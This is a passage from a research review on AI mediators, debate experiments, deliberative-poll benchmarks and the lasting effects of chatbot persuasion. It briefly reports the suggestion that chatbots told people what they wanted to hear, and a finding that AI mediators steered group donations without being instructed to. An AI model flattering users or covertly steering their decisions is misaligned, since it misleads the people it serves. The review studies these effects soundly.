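Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both sceptics and people with mainstream views. The larger benefit that the abstract reports for people with mainstream views, 15.2 points, is the gap between their final scores after debate and after consultancy. Half of that gap arose because the single adviser in consultancy made them less accurate. The equivalent gap for sceptics, 4.7 points, could easily be due to chance.

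People were also less overconfident after debates than after consultancy, a session with one adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between how confident people are and whether they turn out to be right. Perfect confidence in correct answers scores 0, and always saying "50 per cent" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than if they had always said "50 per cent", and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

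Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judgements on scientific and technical topics that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Their five experiments had 507 human judges. In the main one, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

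The debate group initially scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of its gain could have come from people who lost confidence in a wrong belief and then guessed. The final scores after debate and consultancy differed by about 9 percentage points, but the percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance.

In another experiment, people discussed the debate they had read in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. When Carro and colleagues instead combined people's separate answers into a group vote that gave confident people more weight, the groups were right 65.3 per cent of the time. The discussions were short, but the result gives some reason to doubt that talking things over brings people closer to the truth.

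### When one reliable adviser would do better

Consultancy does not fairly represent a good adviser, because the model has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Rahman and colleagues also break down their results by whether the adviser was right. Their combined results show that judges finished with the correct answer in about 84 per cent of sessions where the adviser argued for that answer, and in about 37 per cent of sessions where the adviser argued for a wrong one.

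If an adviser were right with probability *p*, people would therefore judge correctly roughly 84*p* + 37(1 − *p*) per cent of the time. This equals debate's 70 per cent when *p* is about 0.7. A more reliable adviser would do better than debate, and a less reliable one worse, assuming that people followed it just as readily.

A separate experiment fits this estimate fairly well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a GPT-4 model that was right 75 per cent of the time, and told them it was usually but not always right. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they talked with it. Reading both arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the model got wrong.

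Hearing both sides therefore protects people most when their adviser is unreliable. But debate has its own weakness. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that presentation alone moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, right or wrong.

### False balance

A mediator that must never imply that one person is more justified than the other risks what critics of news reporting call false balance. For example, a report that quotes one expert from each side can make a settled question look open.

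Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people correct for false balance when they have the information to do so. Participants saw a table showing how many film critics had liked a film, or how many economists agreed with a statement. Some of them also read one comment from each side, and knew how Koehler had picked the comments. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between topics on which the experts largely agreed and topics on which they were split, even though they had also seen the numbers.

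Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that, on the uncontroversial issues, people who had read the comments were about one-third less likely to believe that the experts had reached a consensus. They were also slightly less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy.

A mediator could easily have the same effect. If Ruth said something that nearly every researcher accepts and Dale denied it, one courteous sentence about each position would make the two look evenly matched. Adding that most researchers side with Ruth might not fully correct that impression, since Koehler's participants showed the effect even with exact numbers in front of them.

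Still, it would probably help. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement emphasising the expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) examine two other remedies for public discussions, inviting more defenders of the consensus than deniers and warning the audience about false balance beforehand. A mediator could give such a warning. It can't change who is in the conversation, but it could devote more of its words to the better-supported position.

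That would break a strict neutrality rule, and it might make people trust the mediator less. PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* quotes Dubey, a researcher whose team built a chatbot that presented mainstream and alternative views of climate change side by side. People of all kinds, including those who distrust the mainstream media, found it refreshingly balanced. Dubey worries that presenting views this way could make fringe ones look as well supported as the scientific consensus.

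In the debate experiments, people became more accurate even though the false answer got half the time, which seems to count against the worry. But the debaters answered each other, whereas the comments in Koehler's experiments went unanswered. Koehler also asked people what the experts thought, not who was right. Perhaps equal time does less harm if each claim gets a reply. If so, a mediator should ask Dale to respond to Ruth's best evidence instead of summarising their views side by side, though nobody has compared the two approaches.

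### What people conclude after deliberating

In disputes about values, we can't check a changed judgement against a known correct answer. An alternative is to find out what people conclude when they have time to think, balanced information and opponents to talk to. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, try to do this. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them vetted briefing materials, put them in small groups for structured discussion, and let them question experts who disagree. Then they ask the same survey questions again.

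In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used these polls to assess the influence of chatbots. They took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots themselves. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of six models and one of 12 topics. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest chatted about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their assigned topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

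Hewitt and colleagues make the comparison separately for each proposal. For example, if the average participant in a poll came to favour a wealth tax more, they check whether the average person who discussed taxes with a chatbot did too.

The two sets of changes generally went in the same direction. The association was statistically significant for the proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). An association at least this strong would rarely arise by chance, but the p-values don't measure how closely the changes matched. Random noise in both the polls and the experiment makes the association look weaker than it is. People who had talked about travel showed no such association, so it seems to have come from discussing the issue, not merely from using a chatbot.

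The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek's V3.1. Newer versions have since superseded all six. Hewitt and colleagues found no overall difference in how the models influenced people. One of the 12 topics, emissions targets, showed a difference, but it disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Participants found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities, but these ratings did not correspond to clear differences in influence.

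The only instruction these models had when discussing an issue was to keep their name and maker secret. The experiment therefore compared the models' default behaviour, and can't show whether an accommodating or a questioning prompt would bring people closer to the poll results.

The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't detectably change after the chats (it rose by 0.03). Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the chats, though not by clearly more than in the travel group. This is compatible with the main result, because the average can move in the right direction while opinions spread out. If two people start at 4 and 6, their average rises from 5 to 6 whether they both finish at 6 or finish at 4 and 8.

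So the same chatbot conversations did fairly well by the standard of deliberation but didn't make people's views more moderate. The lack of moderation also fits poorly with Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots nudge people away from the extremes. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than a human opponent would, but they didn't test this.

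### Do the polls deserve to be the standard?

Deliberative polls are attractive because people can agree on the procedure without agreeing on the outcome. Before they knew which way opinion would move, Ruth and Dale might both accept that citizens should hear good arguments from each side, question experts and then decide. Participants also tend to know more after a poll, so social pressure alone is unlikely to explain the changes in their opinions.

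Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, however, that nobody can write the briefing materials from a completely neutral position. A critic who suspects bias in a mediator's prompt can suspect it in the briefing for the same reasons. If chatbots and polls drew on the same kind of expert opinion, they could agree because they shared a slant. Hewitt and colleagues add that the standard comes from Western liberal democracy and that all their data are American.

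Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because too much had changed since the last poll on it. Half of the topics they kept concern chatbots, and none concerns guns. The benchmark is therefore least informative about the long-running disputes over identity that people most want mediated. The evidence that deliberation reduces polarisation is also mainly about complex policy questions rather than symbolic ones.

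A more serious problem is that a poll can be wrong. If a chatbot gave people an important fact that the briefing had left out, and they changed their minds in the opposite direction to the poll, the chatbot would score worse on the benchmark. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and say developers shouldn't train models to match the polls. Matching a poll also doesn't prove that the reasoning was good.

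Enríquez and colleagues call for benchmarks that assess the quality of the deliberation itself. Their proposed measures include whether people have coherent preferences and consider other perspectives, and whether a group reaches consensus. Coherence and perspective-taking seem useful for judging a mediator. Consensus is a more doubtful measure, because two people can agree on a mistake, and rewarding agreement brings back the problem with the middle of the scale. None of the three measures would detect the difference between mediators X and Y.

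The polls may be more useful for identifying cases to investigate than as a target. Hewitt and colleagues recommend that researchers investigate any proposal on which a model moves people strongly against the result of a poll. With a mediator, researchers would read the conversations to find out which arguments changed people's minds, and then judge whether those arguments were good.

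## Do the effects hold in live debates, under an AI label, and over time?

*The Disagreement Lab* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 100 educational institutions in North America use Sway, an AI tool that pairs students who hold different views. A student using such a tool argues with a real person, probably knows that an AI is involved, and may still feel the effects weeks later. In many experiments, by contrast, participants read a quarrel between strangers, or answer the last question a few minutes after the first.

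### Watching a mediator and arguing in front of one

Observers tend to like AI mediators. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues used recordings of role-played disputes about a basketball jersey. The buyer believes she ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey and got a generic one, while the seller believes the jersey was never listed as a Kobe Bryant one. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they argue about a refund, the reviews and who should apologise.

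People with no training in mediation and GPT-4 each read these recordings one message at a time and chose when to step in and what to write. Another 106 people then compared an AI intervention with a human one, without knowing which was which, and 71 of them thought the AI's would do more to resolve the dispute. But the buyer and seller never saw these messages, because their dispute was already over.

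In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) ran the same scenario live. The 164 people who played the seller had either an AI mediator built on GPT-5 models, an untrained human mediator, or no mediator. GPT-4o always played the buyer, partly to make sure there was enough anger to mediate.

The dispute ended without a deal in 47 per cent of cases with the AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human one. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). An experiment would need about 340 disputes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap between 47 and 58 per cent, but these groups had 55 and 50. The observers may have been right, but the live experiment doesn't show that the mediator they preferred settles more disputes.

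Hale and Gratch found some evidence that the AI mediator calmed people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 just before the AI spoke to 0.18 just after. Human mediators produced no detectable drop. Anger might also subside by itself after a peak, so Hale and Gratch checked the disputes without a mediator at the points where the AI would have stepped in, and found no detectable drop there either. The main weakness is that a language model scored the emotions. Its scores correlated moderately with people's scores for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for fear (0.03), and the measure of negative emotion combined anger, fear and sadness.

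The AI mediator also suggested a trade at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. For example, it proposed in one message that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the shipping, and that both sides update their reviews. When the two sides had very different priorities, they seemed to reach deals worth more to them jointly with the AI mediator than with a human one, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

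Trades like this work because a seller who cares most about her reputation can give up the refund, and a buyer who cares most about the refund can give up the review. The mediators could also see how many points out of 100 each side had given each issue. Ruth and Dale have nothing comparable to exchange. If Ruth thinks background checks save lives, she is unlikely to give them up for an apology, and the offer might offend her. A seller can also accept a deal while still certain that the buyer misread the listing, so even a clear fall in failed disputes would be weak evidence of how anyone judged the arguments. The calming effect seems more likely to carry over to politics, but nobody asked the sellers whether they found the buyer's case any stronger.

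In a second study, Hale and colleagues collected 98 live disputes between people, each with an untrained human mediator. The more closely a mediator's behaviour matched what GPT-4o would have done, the better the outcome. This might mean that GPT-4o makes good choices about how to mediate. It might also mean that some disputes were easy and would have ended well anyway, with both the mediator and GPT-4o mostly staying silent.

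### Live groups that discuss policy

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, GUIDE, that is closer to political debate. Groups of three people were given several tasks: discussing a contested policy without having to agree, dividing money, and choosing a charity. Everyone knew that the mediator was an AI. For some groups, the mediator used prompts that the researchers had written for each task, based partly on the work of Govers and colleagues. For later groups, it followed 53 rules that a language model had derived from the first groups' conversations and feedback.

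The new rules did better in tests on recorded conversations, where a language model compared the two mediators' choices at 736 points and rated the new one's better 61 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Live participants were no more satisfied with the new mediator, relative to how willing they had been to have a mediator. They reported less friction and anger (1.42 on a five-point scale, against 1.60), and the new mediator spoke about a quarter less often. But the researchers did not assign people to the two mediators at random, and the later participants began with lower expectations of AI, so even these differences are uncertain.

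Liu and colleagues point out that the judge considered one decision at a time. Staying silent may be the better choice at each moment, yet a mediator that nearly always stays silent can seem useless to the people in the chat. Each observer in the jersey study likewise saw only a single point in a dispute.

With either mediator, people in the policy discussions moved an average of 0.15 points towards the proposal on a five-point scale. This fits the view that a mediator's manner has little effect on opinions. But every group had a mediator, so discussion alone might have produced the shift.

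The charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues did include a condition without a mediator. Participants preferred having one, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But with a mediator, people's contributions were no more equal, and groups did not agree detectably more. Agreement had little room to rise, since the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion.

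The mediators did change where some of the money went. People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one prompt and 3.8 points less with the other than without a mediator. Transcripts suggest that the mediators made participants' unusual proposals look more legitimate by repeating them. The drop in donations was an exploratory finding about one of nine charities, and no one had told the mediators to steer the money. Still, participants reported more trust in the process when a mediator was influencing the result, which is part of what critics of AI mediators fear.

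AI has also facilitated contact between groups in a real conflict. In *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues studied 128 Afghans from ethnic groups with a long history of hostility. The reported benefit concerned feelings about people, not judgements of arguments.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, people who had reflected with an AI before a group discussion reported a deeper understanding of opposing reasoning. This result comes closer to argument evaluation, but the understanding was self-reported and the AI took no part in the discussion.

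### The same message from an AI and from a person

The sellers in the jersey experiment learned only at the end that the buyer, and sometimes the mediator, was an AI. A public forum could hardly hide its use of AI for long, so it matters whether people respond differently when they know.

The survey from the *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* project tested whether an AI label affects how people rate a mediator's messages in heated conversations. It showed people the same messages, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human.

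The AI label lowered ratings of both warmth and competence, although people often see machines as cold but capable. The researchers take this to mean that people doubt an AI's social judgement in emotional situations. This is awkward for designers, because the messages people liked best, such as those that validate emotions, depend on that judgement.

According to the project's summary, people who had been exposed to the AI mediator were much less averse to it than people who had not, so the penalty may shrink as people get used to AI mediators. The summary doesn't include the size of the penalty. The project's live experiment could test whether the popular interventions also improve conversations, but no results seem to have appeared.

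Other studies suggest that the label matters when an AI offers warmth. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that the AI was better than humans at building closeness only when people thought it was human. *Managing Anger* (2026) similarly describes how AI that helps people rethink what made them angry works less well when they know the help comes from an AI.

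### Facts from a chatbot that people know is a chatbot

An AI label might weaken a mediator's effect less if the mediator mainly supplies information. The best evidence comes from AI debate partners that argue against conspiracy theories. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* reports an experiment with 554 people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Some talked with a chatbot labelled as AI, some with a chatbot labelled as human, and a control group had no such conversation.

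On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and 12.9 points with the human label, and rose by 0.8 points in the control group. The chatbot still reduced belief when people thought it was an AI, but by about half as much as when they thought it was human.

People also saw the supposed human as more neutral, by about half a standard deviation. In the researchers' analysis, this difference accounted for more than 60 per cent of the gap between the labels. This is a reason to doubt that people will trust an AI mediator because they think a machine is impartial. But the analysis is correlational, and people may have judged the chatbot more neutral because they had changed their minds.

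The label may not be the only thing that differed between the groups. The researchers used a second prompt to make messages sound human, with small errors, no compliments and no summary of what the person believed. That prompt also told the model to write as an expert. If only the group with the human label got the rewritten messages, the wording or the claim to expertise could explain part of the gap. The less courteous version would also have changed more minds.

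A separate experiment with 955 people found no such penalty. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a test of whether the same kind of dialogue works when people think a human is writing. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that how much beliefs changed did not depend on whether people saw the AI as a machine or a person. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* likewise reports no detectable effect of disclosure on the number of arguments people mentioned.

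These studies suggest that an AI label doesn't stop information from having an effect, though it may weaken that effect. The case for a cooperative mediator is more vulnerable to the label because it depends on people feeling understood. If Dale reads "your worry makes sense" and thinks a machine can't know what worry is, the message may do little for him. A test would have to vary both the label and the strategy in a live debate, then ask participants to rate each other's arguments.

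Studies that rely on volunteers may also underestimate the effect of an AI label, because people who dislike AI mediation are less likely to join. Participants in GUIDE rated their attitude to AI mediation at around 4 out of 5 before they began. On a real forum, people who dislike the idea might leave.

### Seven weeks later

A strategy's effect may fade within days. In a University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) followed people for longer than most studies of AI persuasion do. The AI debate partner, built on the long-outdated GPT-3.5, argued that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. Sheen chose this topic partly because most economists support the idea and most of the public does not.

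The participants were 632 Americans. One group only explained their view in writing. The others could reply to the chatbot three times while it used one of four kinds of argument. Utilitarian arguments were about the lives that a kidney market would save, and deontological arguments were about people's right to decide about their own bodies. Emotional arguments appealed to compassion for patients. Narrative arguments used a story, such as that of Leila, a village woman with kidney failure who could not legally buy the organ she needed.

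The table shows how far each group's opinion had moved from its starting point. Here, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The first narrative figure is calculated from the thesis's test results.

| Type of argument | Straight after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.47* | 0.37* | 0.19 | 0.25 |
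| Deontological | 0.28* | 0.27* | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotional | 0.23* | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Narrative | 0.52* | 0.34* | 0.22* | 0.24 |
| None (own view in writing) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

All four kinds of argument worked on the first day, and Sheen found no clear difference between them. At seven weeks, only the narrative group still differed significantly from its baseline.

Strategies that look equally effective at first could plausibly differ in how long their effects last. People may remember Leila when they have forgotten how many patients are on a waiting list. An appeal to compassion may lose its force once the feeling passes. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who have worked through an argument should keep their new opinion longer than people who went along with it. Sheen cites earlier research in which the effects of stories lasted, so the narrative result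 is not a complete surprise.

Chance explains the pattern at least as well. At seven weeks, the narrative effect was 0.22 (p = 0.045) and the utilitarian effect was 0.19 (p = 0.08). The two effects are almost the same size, although only the narrative effect is significant, with a p-value just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. When Sheen tested directly whether the groups had changed by different amounts after seven weeks, there was no evidence of a difference (p = 0.77).

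If all four strategies had the same lasting effect, about 0.18, each would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of reaching significance with just under 90 people left in each group. Exactly one of the four would reach significance in about 35 per cent of such experiments, and it would look like the best strategy even though it was no better than the others. At 18 weeks, no single strategy had a significant effect, and the utilitarian effect was very slightly larger than the narrative one.

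Even the lasting effect of the chatbot as a whole is uncertain. With the four chatbot groups combined, people were still more favourable to kidney markets after 18 weeks than at the start (4.27 against 3.95 on a nine-point scale). But their change was not detectably larger than the writing group's at seven weeks (p = 0.20) or 18 weeks (p = 0.15).

The study also lost 45 per cent of its participants over 18 weeks. Of the original 632, 499 answered after one week, 449 after seven and 350 after 18. Sheen suspects that dropout was related to people's initial views and thinks it probably made the effects look smaller. But dropout could also have made them look larger, if people the chatbot had annoyed were less willing to come back.

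### What lasts, an opinion or a judgement?

Larger studies give better evidence that conversations with AI can have lasting effects. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) reports that evidence-based conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent among 2,190 believers, and that the effect was still there two months later. Hackenburg and colleagues also found effects on political opinions after a month, as did Walter. Those chatbots relied heavily on facts and arguments, so lasting change does not seem to require a story.

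People can keep an opinion after forgetting the argument for it. In a second experiment, on kidney markets and free trade, Sheen asked people a week later what the chatbot had argued. Those who remembered the conversation more vividly had changed their opinions slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but how accurately people remembered the argument made almost no difference (−0.01). The people whose opinions changed may have weighed the argument properly at the time, then kept the conclusion and forgotten the reasons, as people often do with books. Or they may have been impressed by the conversation and never weighed the argument at all.

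A follow-up survey therefore needs to ask people to rate arguments again, including some new ones, as well as give their opinion. The closest evidence comes from a trial by Jaidka and colleagues, in which a chatbot slightly improved people's ability to judge news captions, but the improvement disappeared within a week. No study of an AI mediator seems to have checked how people judge arguments weeks later.

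Most of these studies also test a single conversation, whereas Ruth might meet her forum's mediator every time she posts. Repetition could strengthen a small effect or make people more comfortable with an AI mediator, but it could also lead them to skip its messages. Parisi and colleagues suspect that some of their participants' enthusiasm came from novelty, which would soon wear off with a mediator that posts every day.
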